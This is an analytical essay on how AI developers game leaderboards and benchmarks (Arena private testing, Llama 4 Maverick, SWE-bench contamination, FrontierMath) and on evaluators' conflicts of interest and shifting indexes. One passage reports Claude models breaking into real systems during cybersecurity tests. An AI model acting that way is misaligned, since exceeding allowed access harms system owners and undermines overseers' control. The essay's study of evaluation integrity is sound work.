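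Singh and colleagues and LMArena largely agree on how much a developer can gain by luck from testing many copies of a model and keeping the best score. For 50 identical copies, Singh and colleagues estimate 18 points, using an approximation that runs somewhat high. The exact figure for a bell curve is 14, and LMArena's simulation gives 11. They disagree about whether the rest of the gain, beyond luck, is a problem. LMArena argues that "A good benchmark should help people find the best model", so in its view a developer that uses the votes to choose its best version has done nothing wrong.

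That is a good argument about the released model, but investors and journalists often treat a rank as a sign of how good the developer is. Suppose one company's versions have an average true rating of 1,200, and it releases the best of 27, which has a true rating of about 1,238. Another company's versions average 1,220, and it enters just one, rated about 1,220. Voters do prefer the first company's model, but the second company is better at making models, and investors who relied on the ranking would conclude the opposite.

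It is less clear whether every developer had the same opportunity to test private models. LMArena replied that anyone could test as many as its system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied having an "unstated policy", saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several versions, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed this.

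### Practising on Arena's questions

Developers also receive the questions that Arena's users ask their models, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Developers receive more questions when they test more versions of a model. When Cohere tested three versions at once instead of one, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

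LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because, by its own count, open models make up 40.9% of the ranking. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The 8.8% figure excludes open-weight models, such as Llama, whose developers publish the trained model but not everything needed to recreate it. With both groups included, the researchers' total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

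Some models also appeared far more often than others. One OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers sampled on their busiest days, while the small developer Reka peaked at 3.3%. The daily samples contained 100 to 150 battles, and OpenAI's peak came a day after the date in the model's name, when Arena had good reason to collect votes quickly. Arena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. This gave more data to the companies that were already ahead.

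To find out how useful the data was, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, varying the share of Arena conversations in the final stage of training. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects.

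| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge marking 500 fixed questions is not the same as people voting on new ones. The researchers replied that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But that correlation comes from models trained in the ordinary way, and it might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations.

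The flat exam result also doesn't show that the gain was narrow, because a model that had become much better at helping people with everyday questions might not improve on a multiple-choice exam either. A second test of conversation, with questions from people who do not use Arena, would have been a better check.

In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the December 2024 questions came up again word for word in January. A developer who has one month's questions therefore has a small part of the next month's test.

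The mix of questions also changes over time, which can make old ratings misleading. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If model A beats B and B beats C, Arena infers that A would probably beat C, but this works only if the matches test the same skills. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models rarely appeared in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking of the other three.

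Singh and colleagues argue that these retirements put open models at a disadvantage, though the difference was fairly small. About 88% of open-weight models had dropped out, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The announcement reported an Arena rating of 1,417 for Maverick, near the top of the ranking. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that the same sentence attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

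Users had already noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere. Arena responded within days by publishing more than 2,000 of the battles and adding the released model to its ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder, the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal.

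Meta had not completely hidden the difference, but a reader who saw only the rating would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the product. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, later told the *Financial Times* that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. He was also openly critical of Meta's management, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account fits what Arena had found.

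Optimizing a model for conversation is reasonable, especially for a company that puts chatbots in its messaging apps. If Meta had released the experimental version, its score of 1,417 would have fairly described how much voters liked it. But customers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, without the benefit of that optimization.

### What Arena changed, and what it still allows

Developers can still test several private versions of a model and publish only the best, and this practice is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

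Arena has changed how it treats the winner's score. Under an earlier policy, LMArena marked a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a "preliminary" label to any model whose votes came from private testing, regardless of how many versions the developer had tested. The new rule doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove the label.

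New public votes reduce a lucky gain only gradually if Arena counts them together with the private ones. For example, a model that gained 10 points by luck from 3,000 private votes would still have about 6 of those points after 2,000 public votes. Counting only the public votes would remove the whole gain at once, but it would make the rating less precise.

A developer that wants its score on the leaderboard before the general release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which directly addresses the Maverick problem. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena publicly lists the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. By October, Arena had also dropped a line that let developers of public models choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's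 question.

The researchers had also wanted Arena to permanently publish the score of every privately tested version and limit each developer to about three such versions at a time, but Arena has done neither. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model before its rating stabilizes, although testing of a public model can't be stopped once it has begun. Arena still gives developers conversations from the private tests to help them improve their models.

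### Leaked questions and look-alike tasks

Contamination is easiest when a benchmark consists of public material that developers would train on anyway. SWE-bench, a programming test, uses 2,294 real problems from open-source projects on GitHub, where the solutions are also posted. A model tries to fix each problem, and succeeds if its fix passes the project's own automated tests. By early 2026, the best models were scoring near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

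In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on that subset. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) summarizes its reasons. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

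OpenAI had identified flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems. These flaws would normally lower scores and memorized answers would raise them, so it is hard to say whether 80% was too high or too low. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84%, which left little room for honest improvement. At that point, further gains might come from remembering the answers that faulty tests accepted, and a developer whose model was better at programming might not get a better score.

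A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code bought from companies. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder tasks, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

Testing an older model whose training ended before the public questions appeared can help separate the two. Suppose the older model scores 30% on the public test and 20% on the private one, while a newer model scores 70% and 45%. Neither set could have been in the older model's training data, so its 10-point gap reflects difficulty. The newer model's gap is 25 points, and the additional 15 may come from leaked answers or from training aimed at the public test. The estimate is rough because a harder test may not lower every model's score by the same number of points.

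Another method tests whether a model knows something it could only have learned from the test itself. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could do it. A model that understands the subject can work out the right answer, but it is unlikely to guess which wrong answer the examiner invented.

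None of these checks is dependable. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing method consistently detects every kind of contamination. They use the evidence to argue that machines can never have general intelligence, but contamination can't support so large a claim. If a test has leaked, its scores are unreliable, but the model may still be very good.

A developer can also raise its score without any leak by training its model on thousands of exercises written to resemble the test. Cohere's experiment with Arena conversations was a mild version of this. Searching the training data for copied questions won't reveal the practice, because there are none, and new questions in the same format may not reveal it either, because the model has practised that format. The best evidence would come from giving the model the same kind of work in a different form,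 such as with an unfamiliar programming tool, and this is one reason evaluators have been moving to private tests.

### What launch announcements show

A developer can also improve the scores the public sees without changing the model, by choosing which benchmarks and rivals to include. Google chose both for its Gemini 4 Carbon table, in which the model led on most lines. Such choices can have a large effect. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between them on any one benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer publishes accurate scores for only the benchmarks its model wins, its average lead will be 4 points. Its rival can show an equally accurate 4-point lead by publishing the other benchmarks.

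The choice of rivals matters just as much. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) calls Scout the best model "in its class" and compares it with Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Mistral 3.1. Scout uses 17 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time, which makes it look similar in size to the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion. But Scout has 109 billion in total, about four times as many. The number used at a time matters to someone paying for computing time, while the total matters to someone who has to fit the model into memory. Because size can be measured either way, Meta could choose the class in which Scout looked strongest.

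Meta also advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens of text at once. The usual way to test such claims is to hide a sentence in a very long document and ask the model to find it. Interconnects notes that a good model has to pass this test, but that passing is not enough to show it handles long documents well, and points to newer tests such as RULER and NoLiMa. The Decoder reported that the Llama 4 models struggled with long-context tasks despite doing well on standard benchmarks.

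The settings behind a score can be even harder for a reader to check than the choice of benchmark. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark, saying it changed the set-up in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other systems meaningless. On a programming test, a model relies on other software to open files and run code, so two honest testers who choose different software can get very different results.

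A developer has good reason to use the set-up that suits its model best, since customers will probably do the same. An outsider who uses one standard set-up for every model may underestimate some of them. A comparison is misleading when a developer tunes the set-up for its own model but copies its rivals' scores from a standard one. A buyer would need the model's scores from both set-ups to know how much of its lead comes from the model itself.

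### When aiming at a test is a good thing

Developers need to know whether a change has made a model better, and a good benchmark is often the best way they have to find out. Arena's operators defended private testing on these grounds. According to The Decoder, they wrote that if it helps developers optimize for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". In the example with ten versions, 29 of the 32 points gained came from a real improvement in how much voters liked the model.

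How much this helps customers depends on whether they want what the voters want. Singh and colleagues report that Arena's questions come disproportionately from software developers. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, they found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. They also report that Arena limited each question to 12,000 characters at the time, which would exclude many contracts and research papers. A company that tuned its model to this audience might improve it for programmers without making it more useful to a law firm.

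A poor result on a new benchmark can also reflect a developer's priorities. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell several places when the Intelligence Index changed but still led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so Moonshot may have concentrated on command-line work because its customers wanted that. If so, the model should still do well on new questions like those in the old tests and fall behind only on other kinds of work. The October revision can't show whether this happened, because Artificial Analysis changed the kinds of work and the questions at the same time.

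## What happens to evaluators when their scores become valuable?

The companies with the most reason to pay an evaluator are often the ones it ranks. An evaluator that takes their money has a conflict of interest, because it would gain by favouring them. It is biased only if its results do favour them, for instance by ranking a customer's models higher than if the customer had paid nothing. Conflicts of interest are now common in AI evaluation, but there is much less evidence of bias.

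### How Arena became a business

Arena began in 2023 as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. A month later, before it had anything to sell, it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment office. The company, then called LMArena, promised that making money "should never come at the cost of community trust". It launched its first paid product that September.

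| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $600 million | none |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | more than $100 million |

LMArena (2026) described the January valuation as nearly triple the first one. It was about 57 times annualized revenue, according to the research firm Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. The October valuation was no more than 31 times revenue, based on figures in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), so revenue had grown faster than the valuation since January.

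Annualized revenue is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a year, so a company that takes in $8.3 million in one month can report $100 million. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the company had passed that mark in June, eight months after it started selling to companies. Annualized revenue predicts the next year's revenue fairly well for a company that sells subscriptions, but Arena's customers pay for what they use. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Angelopoulos acknowledged the income is not recurring. Sacra adds that Arena's income rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts each customer runs through the site. If developers tested less the next month and Arena took in $5 million, its annualized revenue would drop to $60 million.

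### What developers pay for

The paid service offers AI developers and other companies a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers also get guaranteed delivery dates and samples of the users' feedback, so they can check the analysis. The users supply the votes without pay, in return for free use of the models.

This resembles the issuer-pays arrangement in credit ratings, where S&P's grades rose after it began charging the companies it graded. But a bond issuer pays for the rating, while an AI developer appears in Arena's public ranking for free and pays for analysis. Arena has promised to rank every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and to offer flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open-weight models. The votes come from the public rather than Arena's staff, and Arena publishes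 the code that turns them into ratings, along with part of the data.

The staff decide how often each model appears, when to retire it, how much to correct for style, and how many unreleased versions a developer may test. Any of these decisions could help a large customer without anyone altering a vote.

Arena's financial interest is easiest to see in private testing. If Arena charges by the vote, a developer that tests 27 versions brings in nine times as much revenue as one that tests three, assuming 3,000 votes per version. Arena would therefore lose money by adopting the limit of about three versions at a time that Singh and colleagues recommended. But it defended private testing before it had anything to sell, so its position may also be sincere.

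Private tests also take up some of the votes. Arena's published rules require every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. Up to 80% of battles could therefore involve a model that the public cannot yet use.

The strongest evidence of unequal treatment at Arena predates its first customers. Singh and colleagues attributed the gaps in private testing to preferential treatment, while LMArena said that large developers submit more models because they build more. Either way, fees could not have caused the gaps, because the data end in April 2025, five months before the first paid product. Even without fees, a site that offers people the newest models for free needs the developers' goodwill.

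No comparable study covers the period since Arena began charging. One could follow the research on S&P and compare ratings before and after. Suppose that before September 2025, future customers' models scored 5 points higher on Arena than an unpaid test would predict, while everyone else's scored as predicted. A year later, the gaps are 12 points and 2 points. The customers' gap has grown by 7 points and the others' by 2, so the estimated effect of the payments is 5 points.

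Even that result would be hard to interpret. Arena sells feedback meant to improve its customers' models, so those models' ratings should rise if the product works. Researchers would also need to know who the customers are, and Angelopoulos's announcement mentions AI labs without naming any.

Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, which led the October investment in Arena, also have stakes in companies it ranks. Lightspeed is an investor in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. Those stakes may well be worth more to them than their shares in Arena. There is no public evidence that either firm has tried to influence the ranking.

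### Can reputation keep an evaluator honest?

The usual defence of paid evaluators is that nobody would pay an evaluator whose rankings could be bought. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) presents the company's independence from AI developers as the basis of its business. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena said in October that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on that role.

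This argument is quite strong against outright cheating. Suppose a customer paying $10 million a year threatens to leave unless Arena secretly raises its model's rating. If giving in would keep the customer for five more years, it would save Arena $50 million in revenue. But if exposure would halve Arena's $3.1 billion valuation, it would cost $1.55 billion. Cheating would therefore lose money on average if the chance of exposure were more than 50/1,550, or about 3%. The chance is probably higher, because employees could talk and outsiders can analyse the published votes.

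Arena was willing to embarrass Meta, a large developer, in the statement about Llama 4 Maverick that Willison quotes. This supports the argument from reputation only slightly. Arena was not yet charging developers, and users had already noticed that something was wrong, so keeping quiet would have hurt Arena too.

Reputation does less to discourage rules that favour an evaluator's customers. Arena openly allows developers to test many versions, so there is no secret to expose, even if the rule suits its best customers. The people harmed by a lenient rule may not notice, and most of them can't stop paying in protest because they read the ranking for free. Conversely, Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that Arena could lose trust even if its scoring is sound, because developers both pay it and compete in its ranking.

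A smaller evaluator has less to lose if it is caught cheating. If a firm worth $300 million faced the same $50 million choice, halving its value would cost only $150 million, and cheating would pay unless the chance of exposure was above 33%. Depending on a few customers increases the temptation. Design Arena, a separate company that ranks models by votes on their design work, opened in July 2025 with eight models and about 3,000 users. Sacra estimates that it reached $60 million in annualized revenue a year later, mostly from contracts with a few leading developers. If six developers provided all of that revenue in equal shares, losing one would cost the company a sixth of it.

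Competition between the two companies could help readers, because a distorted ranking is easier to spot next to a sound one. But it also lets developers pay the other company instead, or advertise the second result if the first is disappointing. Credit rating agencies faced similar competition as Fitch grew, and their ratings became more generous even though they had long-established reputations.

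### How Artificial Analysis makes its money

Micah Hill-Smith started comparing AI models on the side in 2023, while building a legal assistant. He and George Cameron launched Artificial Analysis in January 2024. Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, called the firm the "new Gartner of AI", a reference to the company whose reports guide many technology purchases.

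Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and also runs private tests for AI developers, so it too takes money from companies it ranks. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists the standard subscription at $417 a month per user. Large organizations negotiate a price for a package that includes workshops and advice on AI strategy. These prices don't show how much of the firm's income comes from developers, which matters most for judging the conflict of interest.

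Artificial Analysis calls itself independent in its *FAQ*. According to the interview notes on Podverse, this means in practice that the firm chooses and runs its own tests, and that nobody can pay to be in the public ranking. The founders started running tests themselves partly because developers' own figures were hard to compare. For example, Google had used a more elaborate prompting method for Gemini 1.0 Ultra when it reported that the model beat GPT-4 on the MMLU exam.

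The firm has another rule for catching developers that treat testers better than customers. It opens accounts that don't reveal its identity and repeats its tests through them. If a model scores, say, 58 through the firm's usual account and 52 through an anonymous one, and the gap persists when the tests are repeated, the developer is probably serving the testers a better model.

This check works only after release, because before that the developer controls every copy. Artificial Analysis needs early access from the developer to have a score ready on launch day, as it did for Gemini 4 Carbon. A developer that disliked its results could refuse access next time, and the firm would then publish its score after the first headlines. It could still test the model once the public had access, so refusing would only delay a bad result.

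Artificial Analysis has also partnered with a developer it ranks. On 10 November 2026, it and Google DeepMind launched Multimodal Knowledge Agent, a benchmark that tests office work with complicated visual files (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon went on general sale the same day. The new benchmark wasn't one of the nine tests in the index, so it didn't affect Carbon's score, though the timing looks awkward.

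If the firm adds the benchmark to its index, Google DeepMind could have an advantage, because it wrote the benchmark and knows better than anyone what scores well on it. At a weight of 10%, a 10-point advantage on the benchmark would be worth one point on the index, which was Carbon's whole lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

Developers' models also mark some of the tests. In August, Artificial Analysis made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the marker for three benchmarks, replacing three models that included one from Google and one from Alibaba. It said it chose Luna because it agreed closely with human markers. A marker has less room for favouritism here than when judging which of two reports is better, because it mostly compares an answer with a known correct one. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point after the update, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the largest rise, at 2.7 points. Artificial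 Analysis changed a fourth benchmark at the same time, so the score changes don't isolate Luna's effect, but they give no sign that OpenAI benefited.

### Tests written by companies with something to sell

Cognition wrote FrontierCode, which counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index. The company sells a coding agent called Devin. It buys models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, competes with their coding agents and has trained its own coding models.

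Cognition buys models, so it gains if their developers work harder on the skills Devin needs, and a prominent benchmark is a cheap way to encourage them. Other programmers probably want many of the same skills. Cognition also knows a good deal about what makes a code change acceptable, which a neutral body might have to learn from scratch.

Cognition would have an unfair advantage if it entered its own models, because it has seen the answers. It could also pick tasks that suit one supplier. A bias of 6.7 points on FrontierCode would move a model by one point on the index, enough to change the order at the top. There is no public evidence that Cognition has done either, but outsiders would find a small bias hard to detect in a benchmark with 132 tasks.

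Such a conflict matters less when the test has little weight in the index or its vendor has less control over it. Zapier, which sells software for automating office chores, wrote AutomationBench, but the test makes up 5% of the index, so a bias of 20 points on it would move the index by one point. Artificial Analysis also uses its own variant with private tasks, so Zapier has less influence over the result. Until October the index included a banking test from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

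Companies that supply training data have a different interest. Surge AI pays people to write examples and judge answers, and sells the results to AI developers. Public benchmarks help it and its competitor Mercor sell their products, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. If a Surge AI benchmark showed that every leading model was bad at reading tax forms, developers would have a reason to buy examples of people reading them correctly.

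That gives a data supplier a reason to write hard tests, regardless of which model scores best. A test could still favour a customer if the same experts wrote both its questions and the customer's training exercises, because the customer's model would have practised on very similar work. Nobody has shown that Surge AI has sold such an advantage. Checking would mean comparing its customers' training data with its tests, and neither Surge nor its customers have much reason to allow that.

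### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-known case of an evaluator failing to disclose its funding. The research group Epoch AI released the benchmark, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved fewer than 2%.

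Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI later admitted that it had told only "the contributors who explicitly asked", and called this a mistake. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, but outsiders could not verify this.

In April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems, compared with 25% in OpenAI's December test. The drop has several possible innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software. The two tests also used different sets of problems, and the released o3 was not the version OpenAI had tested. Cheating by training on the answers wouldn't easily explain the drop, because it should have helped the released model too.

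The April result is also evidence that Epoch AI was willing to contradict a funder. It had taken OpenAI's money and still published a figure less than half of OpenAI's. But by then it had a strong reason to show its independence, so the result doesn't prove that it would have done the same if nobody had complained.

For later benchmarks, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership, name the funders on release and inform all contributors. It also promised AI companies equitable access, by either publishing the benchmark or letting any company use it for a fee. But the original deal still stood, and OpenAI remained the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, including a harder set of problems added later. Epoch AI acknowledged that this exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's results.

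Epoch AI still works for industry. It aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants, so that it doesn't subsidize its partners, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a stake in the industry's success. But its portfolio is diversified, so it has little to gain from any one model's score.

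### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR does not take payment from AI developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models and computing credits, so a developer can't threaten to withhold fees. But METR studies how models behave before release and inside the companies that build them, so it needs developers to give it access, whereas Artificial Analysis can test a released model as an ordinary customer.

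The developer decides when testers get a model, which version they get and which internal records they may read. In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before release. With less time, testers are more likely to miss an ability or a fault, but the developer can still truthfully say that an outside group tested the model. METR mentioned the problem, which suggests that its need for access had not silenced it. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice if an evaluator softened its wording to stay on good terms with a developer.

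Government testers have the same problem. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, but it relies on developers' cooperation to test models early. The institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers two Claude models and a pre-release snapshot of a third, Opus 4.5. A snapshot is a copy of a model from one point in its development, so the results may not apply to the version customers use if the developer keeps training the model.

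An outside review can help even when the developer selects the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. Anthropic reports that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which its staff came across in August while assembling material to share with METR for its review. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. However, METR still depended on Anthropic to find and hand over the records.

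## How do the tests and rankings themselves change?

Evaluators can respond to gaming, or to better models, by changing the test. Artificial Analysis published five main versions of its Intelligence Index between January and October 2026. By October, none of the ten tests in the January version remained in its original form.

### Five versions in ten months

The January version, v4.0, removed three tests that developers liked to quote in their marketing: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition maths) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles). VentureBeat reports that the top models had reached 73 on the old index and scored 50 or below on the new one. Scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced questions the models mostly got right with harder ones, such as the physics problems in CritPt, where the best score was 11.5%.

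Four more versions followed.

| Version | Added or upgraded | Dropped | Private weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1, June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench | about 20% |
| v4.2, September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| v4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | τ³-Banking | 45% |
| v5, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a harder CritPt | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 60% |

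The last column is the share of the index that comes from tests with private questions or answers. In September, Artificial Analysis called 40% "double the figure from v4.1", which implies 20% for v4.1, but the weights it published in June add up to 18% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The firm gave three main reasons for the changes. It wanted tasks closer to real work, it wanted to make the tests harder to game, and some of the old tests no longer separated the best models. The last reason is why it dropped IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

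A test can gain and lose importance quickly. GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets for 44 occupations, joined the index in January. By June it had the largest weight of any test, at 20%. Artificial Analysis halved its weight in September and removed it in October. A developer that started a long project in June to improve its GDPval-AA score might have finished after the test no longer counted toward the index.

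The timing of a revision matters too. Artificial Analysis said in September that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" during several major launches. That spared developers a rule change just as their models came out, but it also meant the models were ranked partly on a test the firm considered saturated. In October, however, v5 replaced the rules only four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had ranked fourth under the old ones. Moonshot had some warning, because the September announcement said that v5 would have more private tests.

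Putting more weight on private tests can reverse a ranking even if no model changes. Suppose model A scores 60 on the public tests and 30 on the private ones, while model B scores 50 and 40. B overtakes A once the private tests count for more than half of the overall score.

| Private weight | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | 48 | A |
| 40% | 48 | 46 | A |
| 45% | 46.5 | 45.5 | A |
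| 60% | 42 | 44 | B |

At 20%, for instance, A's score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30, or 54. The lead changes at exactly 50%. That change alone doesn't show that A had gamed the public tests.

### Why did Kimi K3.1 Pro fall?

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46 when v5 came out, while the top score stayed at 58. This widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12. Pearl ranked Kimi ninth, down from fourth, in an article published after Gemini 4 Carbon had entered the ranking in first place, so one of the five lost places may be due to that new competitor rather than to v5.

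Both gap figures count Kimi as an open-weight model, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models that people could download, the gap was 12 points under the old rules and 26 under v5. By 4 November, Kimi's weights were available on Moonshot's Hugging Face page, which cut the v5 gap by 14 points without anyone retesting a model. The gap grew under v5 whether or not Kimi is counted as open, but its size depends heavily on that choice.

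Pearl's main explanation is that private questions stopped Kimi from benefiting from "benchmaxxing", or training on old test questions available online. The scores for individual tests allow a rough check of this. The table multiplies each test's score gap between Kimi and Claude Opus 5.5, which led when v5 came out, by the test's weight. Most scores come from Artificial Analysis, but Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

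| Test | Data | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | public | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | public | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | private | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | private | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |
| Other five tests | mixed | | | about 0.5 |

Four tests account for nearly the whole gap, and the two that contribute most have public questions. On the other five tests, which make up half the index, Kimi was almost level with Opus overall. If Kimi's old score had depended mainly on memorized public questions, it should have been less likely to do badly on HLE-Diamond than on most tests, because HLE-Diamond's questions are a cleaned-up selection from an exam that had long been public.

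The private tests don't set Kimi apart either. On FrontierCode, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, almost the same as Kimi, and nobody has blamed Gemini's score on gaming. Kimi's predecessor, K3, did very well on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are all private. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it a rating of 1,543 in July, second only to Claude Fable 5's 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,501.

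The best evidence for gaming comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks anyone can download. K3 scored 13% on it and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, according to 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*. The test counted for 10% of the old index, so that improvement accounted for about 5 of the 11 points between the two models. Artificial Analysis got 67% when it ran the test itself, so Moonshot had not exaggerated the result, but a rerun can't show whether the model had seen the tasks before.

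Terminal-Bench-Science provides a little more evidence. Like Terminal-Bench 4.0, it has models work in a terminal, and Artificial Analysis uses the same supporting software for both tests. Kimi's score drops from 67% on the general tasks to 34% on the scientific ones, while GPT-6 Astra's rises from 59%, as Artificial Analysis measured it in September, to 63%. Kimi's training may have included tasks very similar to those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, or Kimi may be good at using a terminal but weaker at science.

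The physicist Stephen Hsu favours the second explanation. Pearl quotes him as saying that Chinese labs "have not prioritized this area at all", meaning maths and science. Moonshot's launch announcement fits this, since it lists coding, 3D modelling and financial research as the model's main advances. The index doesn't test 3D modelling. Hsu's explanation covers three of the four tests in the table, but not FrontierCode, where Kimi was 20 points behind on ordinary software.

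The change in the mix of tests also hurt Kimi directly, because it removed GDPval-AA, which had made up 10% of the index. Kimi had come third on that test, nearly level with the leader, with a rating of 1,846 against 1,866 for Opus 5.5, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Earlier revisions had also widened the gap, including one that did little to increase the use of private tests. Under the January rules, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. Under the June rules they scored 43 and 55, so the gap doubled from 6 points to 12. The weight of AA-Omniscience, the largest private test at the time, barely changed, from 12.5% to 12%, so harder tasks were enough to widen the gap.

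The September revisions more than doubled the private weight but changed the gaps less. The July scores below are from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the September scores are from its announcement of v4.3.

| Model | v4.1, July | v4.3, September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |

K3 lost only one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If leaked questions had greatly inflated its July score, it should have fallen much further, although the new AA-Briefcase test suited K3 and may have offset part of a drop.

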